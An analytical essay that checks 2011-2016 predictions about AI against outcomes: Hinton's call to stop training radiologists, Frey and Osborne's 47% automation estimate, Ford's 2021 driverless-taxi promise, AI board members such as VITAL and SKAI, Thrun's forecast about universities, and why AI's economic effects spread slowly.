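In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, spoke at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He argued that a program would get far more experience than any doctor, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

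The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object. He separates Hinton's prediction about the ability of AI programs from Hinton's advice. The advice also assumed that reading images is nearly all that radiologists do, and that the number of scans would not grow enough to use up the time saved. If Hinton's assumptions had been right, the advice would have been sensible, because American doctors train in radiology for about five years after medical school, and those who started in 2016 would have qualified just as he expected AI programs to overtake them.

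Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. American programmes offered about 1,200 training places in 2025, a record. The Mayo Clinic has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* in Fortune. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a former president of Spain's national radiology society said that the number of radiologists there had risen, but demand for them had risen more.

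Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton is weaker. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over thirty years, but that is itself a long-range forecast.

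Companies did develop the kind of program Hinton had in mind. By early 2026 the American regulator had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three quarters of them for radiology (Assodigitale, *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro*, 2026). Authorisation allows a company to sell a device but doesn't show how many hospitals use it. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes programs that flag abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and suggest diagnoses.

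Hinton did not say which test a program would have to pass to "do better", so his prediction about ability is hard to score. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that AI performs about as well as a general radiologist on emergency images of the chest, bones and joints, but worse than a specialist in those images. Hinton was right if he meant only some particular tasks, but if he meant the whole range of images, he was wrong about 2021 and apparently about 2026 as well.

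Even a program that beats radiologists may not make them unnecessary. Assodigitale describes a hypothetical case from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, in which a program finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans and radiologists find 90%. If the radiologists' mistakes were unrelated to the program's, they would find four or five of the five nodules it misses in every hundred. In practice both would probably miss some of the same faint nodules, so the gain would be smaller. Wu adds that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, so they still need to learn how to do it.

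AI can also create work. Palazón said that programs often mistake a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, and that such false alarms may lead to more tests. If AI lets each radiologist read 25% more scans but the number of scans grows by 40%, a hospital needs 12% more radiologists (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12).

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said his timeline was off by about a factor of three, which would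 extend his five years to fifteen, ending in 2031. That prediction is still open, but his advice was wrong because hospitals needed the radiologists who began training in 2016.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne made the most quoted estimate of the period. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They calculated this figure in four steps.

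1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations. For each, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They marked 37 occupations as automatable and 33 as not.
2. From a US government database, they chose nine measures of what a job requires, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. These represented three obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.
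3. A statistical model learned how the nine measures related to the 70 marks, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability.
4. They classed occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk, and counted everyone who worked in them.

The probability in step 3 is the model's estimate of how likely the researchers would have been to mark a job as automatable, not the chance that the job will disappear by some date. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, defend the model by noting that it mostly reproduced marks withheld from its training data. This shows that the model had learned the researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

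Some of the researchers' labels look doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that accountants and auditors were marked as fully automatable, although their tasks include interpreting a company's records and interviewing its staff. The condition "given enough data" also left out part of the work, because many of the professionals on the list spend much of their time gathering information. The model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more manual dexterity, although dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation.

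The 0.7 cut-off is also arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk using other cut-offs. Their figure for 0.7 is slightly above 47% because they used somewhat different employment data.

| Cut-off | Workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

### What they claimed about timing

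Osborne and Frey wrote in 2013 that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, but many people took their 47% as a forecast of job losses. In 2018 they replied that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no timeline. Others did forecast losses, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who said several times that robots would probably take about half of all jobs within a decade, according to American Action Forum, a policy institute.

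Osborne and Frey are right that they did not predict 47% unemployment, but they are less convincing about the timeline. Coelli and Borland quote passages in which Osborne and Frey suggest "perhaps a decade or two", treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and expect machines to replace the riskiest occupations "relatively soon". A decade or two from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033.

However, they asked the researchers about the equipment of 2013. Taken literally, the marks meant that machines could already do all the work of an accountant, given the data. No employer could buy such a machine in 2013, so on that reading the claim was false from the start.

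### The lower estimates

Later studies gave much lower figures. Melanie Arntz and colleagues argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, and put 9% of American jobs at risk. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put 14% of jobs in its member countries at high risk, with the share ranging from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia.

Osborne and Frey object that Arntz's team used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation. By that method, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain a gap between 14% and 47%. Coelli and Borland partly agree. They think the 9% estimate is low mainly because the survey behind it sorted workers into only 39 broad occupations, which hides differences between jobs within each group.

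The OECD's result also differs less than it appears to. The OECD gave another 32% of jobs a probability between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would raise its figure from 14% to 46%. All these estimates draw on Frey and Osborne's 70 marks, so if the marks are wrong, the lower figures are unreliable too.

### Testing the estimates against employment

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and by 10.9% in the others. The probabilities were therefore somewhat related to growth, but the relationship mostly disappeared once Coelli and Borland controlled for whether the work was routine. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, compared with 11 to 12% in the other main groups.

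As Osborne and Frey mention, Herbert Simon had already argued in 1960 that computers had their comparative advantage in routine, rule-based work. His idea was a better guide to employment in these five years than the new model. One of the model's worst errors was to put personal care aides at high risk, when their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Five years is only half the shorter period Frey and Osborne suggested, and employment depends on much besides technology. But American payrolls kept growing, from about 137 million jobs at the end of 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. Anyone who expected machines to eliminate nearly half of all jobs within a decade was wrong. The claim that machines will be *able* to do that work by 2033 cannot be judged yet.

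Osborne and Frey cite waiters as a successful prediction. They had marked the job as safe, but their model classed it as at risk, and Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, then opened. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019. Even if it had prospered, it would have shown only that some restaurants can do without waiters. Osborne and Frey also argue that 47% is not extraordinary, since over 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2% are now. That change took most of a century, so the comparison makes the size of their estimate plausible but not the timeline of a decade or two.

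### A panel that split down the middle

For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014), Pew Research Center asked people who follow technology whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

Smith and colleagues invited more than 12,000 people from lists of internet experts and Pew's own mailing list. Only 19% of participants described themselves as research scientists, and a third chose "other" as their main area of interest. The researchers warn that the results represent only the people who answered.

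The question is hard to settle even now. Total employment has grown, but it would have changed without AI too, so an answer requires estimating how many jobs there would be without it. The evidence favours "no", since no study has found large net losses by 2025. But respondents did not have to say how large the difference would be, so any net loss, however small, would have made "yes" correct.

If the answer is "no", 52% of respondents were right, about the same as if they had guessed by tossing a coin. The panel as a whole made no clear forecast. Treating the 48% who said "yes" as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.23 if the answer is "no" and 0.27 if it is "yes", both close to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The 48% is not really a probability, though, because Pew did not ask how sure people were.

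A correct "no" may also rest on a bad reason, since respondents who expected very different futures all gave that answer. Some expected machines to take many jobs and people to create new ones. David Clark of MIT thought devices would still not be "truly autonomous" in 12 years, and Michael Glassman of Ohio State University expected people to be surprised by how limited AI was. Programs that write essays and software have since made Glassman's reason look poor.

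Scoring the panel is more useful where its members agreed. The vast majority expected AI and robotics to spread through much of daily life by 2025, in areas such as health care, transport, customer service and home maintenance. About half of American workers now use AI, so the panel was broadly right about software, but robots do little home maintenance beyond vacuuming and mowing. Frick (2014), in *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, rightly warned that the panel's split should not comfort anyone worried about automation, since disagreement among experts is not evidence that a danger is small.

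### Driverless taxis by 2021

On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a driverless car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). According to The Machinist, an industry magazine, Ford promised a "high-volume" vehicle capable of level 4 automation, meaning it drives itself without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that private buyers would get their cars later in the decade. Ford backed the 2021 date with plans to work with four start-ups and double its Silicon Valley team.

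A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further, predicting that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025.

Neither company met its date. Ford postponed its service in 2020, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, shut down in 2022. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, when people still drove nearly all of its cars. Americans in big cities still own cars.

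Yet a prediction that driverless taxis would be carrying the public in at least one place by 2021 would have been right. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened such a service in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Amazon's Zoox began offering the public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, four years after Ford's date, in vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Chinese company Baidu had driverless taxis in Wuhan and other cities, but most cities still had no such service.

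The technology Ford described was therefore possible, but companies took longer than Ford expected to make it reliable and expand it to more cities. A car that can handle 99% of a journey still needs a driver for the rest. Ford's forecast was wrong about timing and volume. Zimmer's also failed because he assumed that people would give up their own cars within a few years of the technology arriving.

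### Young workers in 2026

These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for its effects in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much language models could help with or take over their tasks.

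They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

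The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they use it mainly as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, so beginners lose more.

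This pattern fits an effect of AI, but other causes are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected to the original version of the study as soon as it came out in 2025. The main alternatives are higher interest rates, which made companies cut hiring, and remote work, which may have made beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both and compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth.

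| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Allowing for education halves the gap, and after allowing for all three factors, the gap is no longer clearly different from zero. Perhaps young graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect graduates' jobs most because it is good at what they learned at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. The numbers are consistent with either explanation.

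There are other reasons for doubt. Some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, as several other research teams have found. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include relatively few small firms. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

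Other studies have mixed results. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports that researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar falls in the hiring of young people for exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours worked. Three American studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. But an effect on beginners might not show up in results for the whole work force, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes research on AI and jobs as still at an early stage.

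Even if AI proves to be the cause, that would not show that Frey and Osborne identified the right jobs. They found that the workers most at risk tended to have less education, whereas the jobs most exposed to language models are more likely to require a degree. They also gave software developers a low probability of automation, but software development is now one of the main examples of an exposed occupation. Heavy job losses in 2027 would support the worry behind the Pew pessimists' answer, but would not make them right about 2025.

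## Boardrooms, governments, schools and courts: forecasts of 2011–2016 checked

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council asked executives and experts when 21 new technologies would reach the mainstream. The Forum published the results that September in *Deep Shift* (2015). Several items were about institutions, where law or custom limits who may make a decision and so might exclude even a capable machine.

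The council received 816 responses from people in information and communications technology. For each item, such as "the first AI machine on a corporate board of directors", respondents chose a period ranging from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The Forum calculated the share who answered ten years or less and presented it as the share expecting the event by 2025. It also calculated the average expected year, leaving out everyone who had answered "never".

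Leaving out the "never" answers affected the boardroom item most, because 30.5% of respondents thought an AI would never sit on a board, the highest "never" share for any item. The other respondents expected it in 2026 on average. The Forum considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number such as 50. If that means 50 years, the average moves to about 2038.

Like the Pew panel's split, these shares are not probabilities. The Forum gave no response rate, and the respondents worked in the industry that would sell these products. The Forum's press release also misreported one result (World Economic Forum, 2015). It listed a robotic pharmacist among the items that over 80% of respondents expected by 2025 but gave the figure as 75%, while the full results showed 86.5%.

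### Censuses, audits and taxes

| Event | Expected it by 2025 | Average year | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government replaces its census with big-data sources | 82.9% | 2023 | Happened decades earlier if population registers count, otherwise no |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | 2025 | No, if AI has to do the whole audit |
| A government collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | 2023 | Yes, if a payment in bitcoin counts |
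| An AI machine sits on a corporate board | 45.2% | 2026 | Disputed |

Denmark took a census entirely from its population registers in 1981, and several other countries have since done the same. If such registers count as "big data", a government had already replaced its census with big data 34 years before the council asked about it. If the term covers only newer sources, such as mobile-phone records, no government had done so by 2025. New Zealand announced in June 2025 that it would drop its traditional census, but it plans to rely on administrative records and surveys.

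The audit item is hard to check, even though it includes a number, because the Forum did not define "performed by". Large accounting firms use AI to search ledgers for odd transactions, but a human auditor still signs the opinion. An audit in which software reads every entry and a person judges the results might or might not count as performed by AI.

Blockchains, the technology behind bitcoin, are shared ledgers of transactions. In November 2018, Ohio began letting businesses pay taxes in bitcoin, which a payment company converted to dollars before the state received it. Very few businesses used the service, and Ohio suspended it within a year.

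These ambiguities can decide whether the forecasters look good or bad. Suppose the shares in the table were probabilities. If a strict judge marked all four events as false, the average Brier score would be 0.50, twice as bad as always saying 50%. If a lenient judge marked all four as true, it would be 0.12, which is very good.

Where the Forum's wording was clear, the respondents were far too optimistic. About 79% expected nine in ten people to have regular internet access by 2025, when the real share was about three quarters. Some 82% expected an implantable mobile phone to be on sale, and 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads, but neither forecast came close. In addition, 64% expected the first city of more than 50,000 people without traffic lights. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already fit that description in 2015, though the Forum meant a city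 where connected cars make the lights unnecessary.

### Has an AI sat on a corporate board?

On 13 May 2014, ten months before the survey, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a program called VITAL was an "equal member" of its board, according to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014). VITAL analysed data on life-science companies and recommended investments. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and vote on investments like the others. If VITAL counts as a board member, the right answer in the Forum's survey was "it has already happened".

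The firm later described the arrangement differently. In a 2017 interview, reprinted in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, managing partner Dmitry Kaminskiy said VITAL was "a member of our board with observer status". An observer has no vote, but the human members had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL's analysis did not support. This effectively gave the program a veto over investments, whereas the other five members could have outvoted an ordinary director. Kaminskiy also credited VITAL with saving the fund from bankruptcy, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

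International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, was clearer from the start about its AI's role. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, it created a non-voting observer position for an AI called Aiden Insight. IHC (2024) reported that Aiden first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024. Aiden follows the discussion and offers analysis and recommendations.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, provided the best candidate three months before the deadline. On 2 October 2025 it presented SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions. The fund also notified the national stock exchange that SKAI had become an independent director.

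The lawyer Ospanov (2025) examined the legal position in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a "natural person" (a human being) to be a director. The fund replied to critics that under its own special law the sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov points out that this provision covers who chooses the directors and does not change who may be one. He also notes that directors sometimes vote by post, and SKAI cannot sign a ballot. If an employee signs for it, that could amount to delegating a director's duties, which the law forbids. He advised investors to ask for written assurances that the fund would compensate them if a board decision were overturned because SKAI had taken part.

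In January 2026 an association of minority shareholders published a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, reported in TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator agreed that only natural persons can be directors and added that this rule also applies to state-owned companies. This is the regulator's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The fund kept SKAI on its list of directors (Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*) until at least May 2026, but it listed SKAI only as a "member", while four of the seven people on the list are titled "independent director".

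Another reason to doubt SKAI's independence is that the prime minister chairs the board and a government ministry owns the language model SKAI runs on. A human director with that relationship to the sole shareholder would have trouble qualifying as independent.

There is also little sign that SKAI has changed any decision. By early January 2026 it had taken part in six meetings with three to seven questions each, so it had cast between 18 and 42 votes. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a manager at the fund said it had voted "for" on practically everything, like the other directors. At its first meeting it reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, a figure a human analyst could also have supplied, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).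 SKAI also gives a written or spoken conclusion on each question, which might influence how the others vote, but nobody outside the boardroom can check whether it does.

| System | Title | Legally valid vote | Known influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | "Equal member", later "observer" | No | The firm would not invest without its support |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | Observer | No | Analysis and recommendations |
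| SKAI, 2025 | Independent director | No, according to the regulator | It voted with the majority |

The event happened in 2014 or 2025 if a title is enough, and VITAL is the stronger candidate if influence is the test. Under company law, it had probably not happened by the end of 2025. The Forum could have avoided the dispute by requiring, for instance, that the system's vote count towards a majority under the law of the company's own country. That is also the most sensible reading of the original item, because the Forum listed fiduciary rights and legal responsibility among the problems an AI director would raise, and a system that only advises raises neither, whatever its title. On this reading, the 45% were wrong about the date, and it is too early to tell whether those who said "never" were right.

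### Albania's AI minister

The same three tests apply to governments. On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had been helping citizens use the government's online services since January. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister" and did not appoint Diella to any post.

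Diella therefore has the title but not the legal office. Rama planned to give it decisions on tenders step by step, so it could still gain real influence. To measure that influence, an outsider would need to know how often officials overrule its assessments and who sets the criteria it applies. The criteria matter because a ministry that can rewrite them keeps its control over who wins.

### Ten universities in fifty years

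In the autumn of 2011 the Stanford computer scientist Sebastian Thrun and his colleague Peter Norvig opened their introductory AI course to anyone online for free. About 160,000 people enrolled and some 23,000 finished. Thrun later founded Udacity, a company offering such courses. In March 2012 *Wired* reported his view that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them. The magazine paraphrased him, so his exact words and degree of confidence are unknown.

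The forecast that only ten universities will remain stays open until 2062, but the early evidence is against it. The world has roughly 20,000 universities. To fall to ten in fifty years at a steady rate, about 14% of those remaining would have to disappear every year, leaving only about 2,400 by 2026. No such fall has happened. The United States has lost several hundred colleges since 2012, many of them small and run for profit, while student numbers worldwide have kept growing. The closures need not come at a steady rate, though, and a forecaster could expect most of them late.

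In 2013 Udacity taught three courses for credit with San Jose State University, and at best about half the students passed in the first term. The university paused the project that summer. In November Thrun told the magazine *Fast Company* that "we have a lousy product", and Udacity moved into job training for adults. The consulting company Accenture bought Udacity in 2024.

Online courses as a whole did not fail, since Coursera, a rival from the same period, has well over 100 million registered users. But Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that only about 3% of participants in MIT's and Harvard's online courses completed them in 2017–18. Thrun was right that one lecturer could reach a hundred thousand people, but the forecast also depended on students finishing without a teacher or classmates nearby, and on employers accepting the result in place of a degree.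 When the pandemic forced nearly all universities to teach online in 2020, most returned to their classrooms as soon as they could.

### The Estonian robot judge

Even a check of whether a court forecast came true can be wrong. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for disputes over less than €7,000. The two sides would upload their documents, the AI would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. A pilot was to start later that year. Lawyers and journalists around the world repeated the story, often as if the system were already in use.

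In February 2022 the ministry published a correction that called the article misleading and said Estonia had no such project and had never had the ambition. The ministry was only looking for ways to automate steps in court procedure. Anyone who had scored the forecast "an AI will decide court cases by 2020" from press reports would have wrongly marked it true for nearly three years.

Small claims are a natural place to start because the sums are low and many cases are alike. But like the arbitration systems in the 1973 product survey, a robot judge would need legal authority to impose its rulings. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers Estonia, classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble states that the final decision must remain with a human.

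### A more cautious panel

In September 2016, a year after the Forum's survey, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI published its first report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030". A panel of 17 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, discussed eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including education, health care, policing and work. They mostly described likely developments and possible obstacles, and gave very few numbers.

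| What the panel expected | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| In many fields AI will replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term | Held so far |
| Online courses will be part of learning at all levels, alongside human teachers | Held |
| Robots will deliver packages and clean offices, but costs and hardware will confine them to narrow uses | Held so far |
| Self-driving transport will "soon be commonplace" | Missed, if "soon" means within ten years |
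| By 2030 cities will rely heavily on AI for public safety, including predictive policing | Open, with mixed signs |
| Machines with long-term goals and intent of their own are unlikely in the near future | Cannot be scored, because there is no agreed test for "intent" |

The panel did much better than Thrun on education. It expected formal education to survive and absorb online courses, as has happened at most universities. In policing, American cities have installed many cameras that read number plates, but Los Angeles dropped its best-known predictive policing program in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned the practice the same year.

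A cautious statement deserves credit only if it rules out something that informed people expected. The statement about tasks and jobs passes this test because it came out in the year Hinton advised against training radiologists, when many people read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment. The limits on robots also went against many forecasts of the time. By contrast, almost any outcome would be consistent with the panel's statement that AI could improve health for millions of people if doctors and patients came to trust it.

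Caution therefore made some of the panel's forecasts more accurate, mainly where the panel named a specific obstacle such as the cost of reliable hardware. It did not help the panel anticipate developments that none of its members were considering. The panel expected AI to spread through schools as tutoring software that teachers and administrators would choose and pay for, and thought that a lack of money and evidence had held it back. The AI that spread fastest after 2022 was a general-purpose chatbot that pupils found for themselves and used to write their homework.

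## Why a correct forecast of AI ability can still miss its effects on society

Kurzweil was roughly right that computing would keep getting cheaper, but he expected the American economy to grow faster as a result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* reports that real growth stayed on its old trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. In 2024 Kurzweil conceded there was a "productivity puzzle".

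### From an ability to an effect

Suppose someone correctly predicts that by 2030 a program will be able to grade school essays as accurately as an experienced teacher. Five more things have to happen before the program improves pupils' results.

1. A company turns the program into a reliable product that copes with bad handwriting, odd answers and attempts to cheat.
2. Exam boards and education ministries permit a machine's grades to count.
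3. Schools adopt the product, and teachers actually use it.
4. Schools reorganise their work, so that the hours saved go into something useful, such as teaching in small groups.
5. Pupils learn enough more for the difference to show in their results.

If better results depend on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who sees that each step is likely may therefore overestimate the chance of better results, even after correctly forecasting the program's ability. The steps also take time, and one that is 80% likely to happen eventually may be much less likely to happen by 2035.

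Multiplying probabilities can mislead too, if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears the early hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Similarly, if the grading program proves very reliable, exam boards are more likely to allow it and schools are more likely to buy it.

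The table shows how much this matters when every step has an 80% chance overall.

| How the five steps are related | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 33% |
| Conditions are equally likely to be good (95% for each step) or bad (65% for each step) | 44% |
| They all succeed or all fail together | 80% |
| Exactly one of them always fails | 0% |

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People who estimate the steps one by one easily forget to make this assumption.

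Several routes may also lead to the same result. Pupils could get comments on their essays from a chatbot at home, for example, without waiting for an exam board or a school. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. If both depend on the same reliable product, that chance falls to 52%. A forecaster who considers only the official route will underestimate the chance of an effect.

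### Forty years of electric motors

The standard evidence that these steps take a long time comes from American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one massive engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Electric motors were driving some machines by about 1883. But in 1899 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929.

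At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This often required a new building and changed how managers hired, trained and supervised workers. Productivity growth finally sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

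In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) applied the same reasoning to computers. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, organisations, laws and habits, and putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Some economists thought the statistics missed the gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought the gains were real but slow to arrive, and that a strong recovery in productivity growth was possible. American productivity growth roughly doubled between the mid-1990s and about 2004 but then fell back, so the record supports him only in part.

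David also used the term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for the common error of seeing the distant future clearly but missing the obstacles just ahead. An engineer in 1899 who expected electricity to transform factories would have been right, but could easily have expected it twenty years too soon.

But factories are an unusually slow case. Buildings and steam engines last for decades, and an owner whose old plant still ran well had little reason to scrap it. Their history is evidence that long delays can happen, but it is a poor basis for predicting the length of the next one.

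### Investment that the statistics miss

Official statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a week. It moves ten of them from production to redesigning its work around a new machine, and output falls to 90. The statistics record a 10% drop in productivity, although those ten workers are creating a valuable asset, a better way of running the firm. When they finish, the firm makes 120 units. The statistics now record growth of a third, which is too high because they leave out the firm's investment in the redesign.

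Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe in *The Productivity J-Curve*. After counting hidden investments related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. In their 2018 working paper, they estimated the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The widening gap added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, too little to turn a disappointing period into a boom. They also found in the working paper that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

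The J-curve can also be used to excuse poor productivity figures, which are expected early in the life of a useful technology but would also result from a useless one. To tell the two apart, economists need separate evidence of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from what investors pay for companies, so their method would overestimate it if investors were too optimistic.

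### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

1. **Effects come from use.** Better AI methods bring benefits and risks mainly once people build products with them and put those products to work.
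2. **Use spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous.** Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases after doing well in tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
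3. **People and organisations change slowly even where mistakes are cheap.** In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
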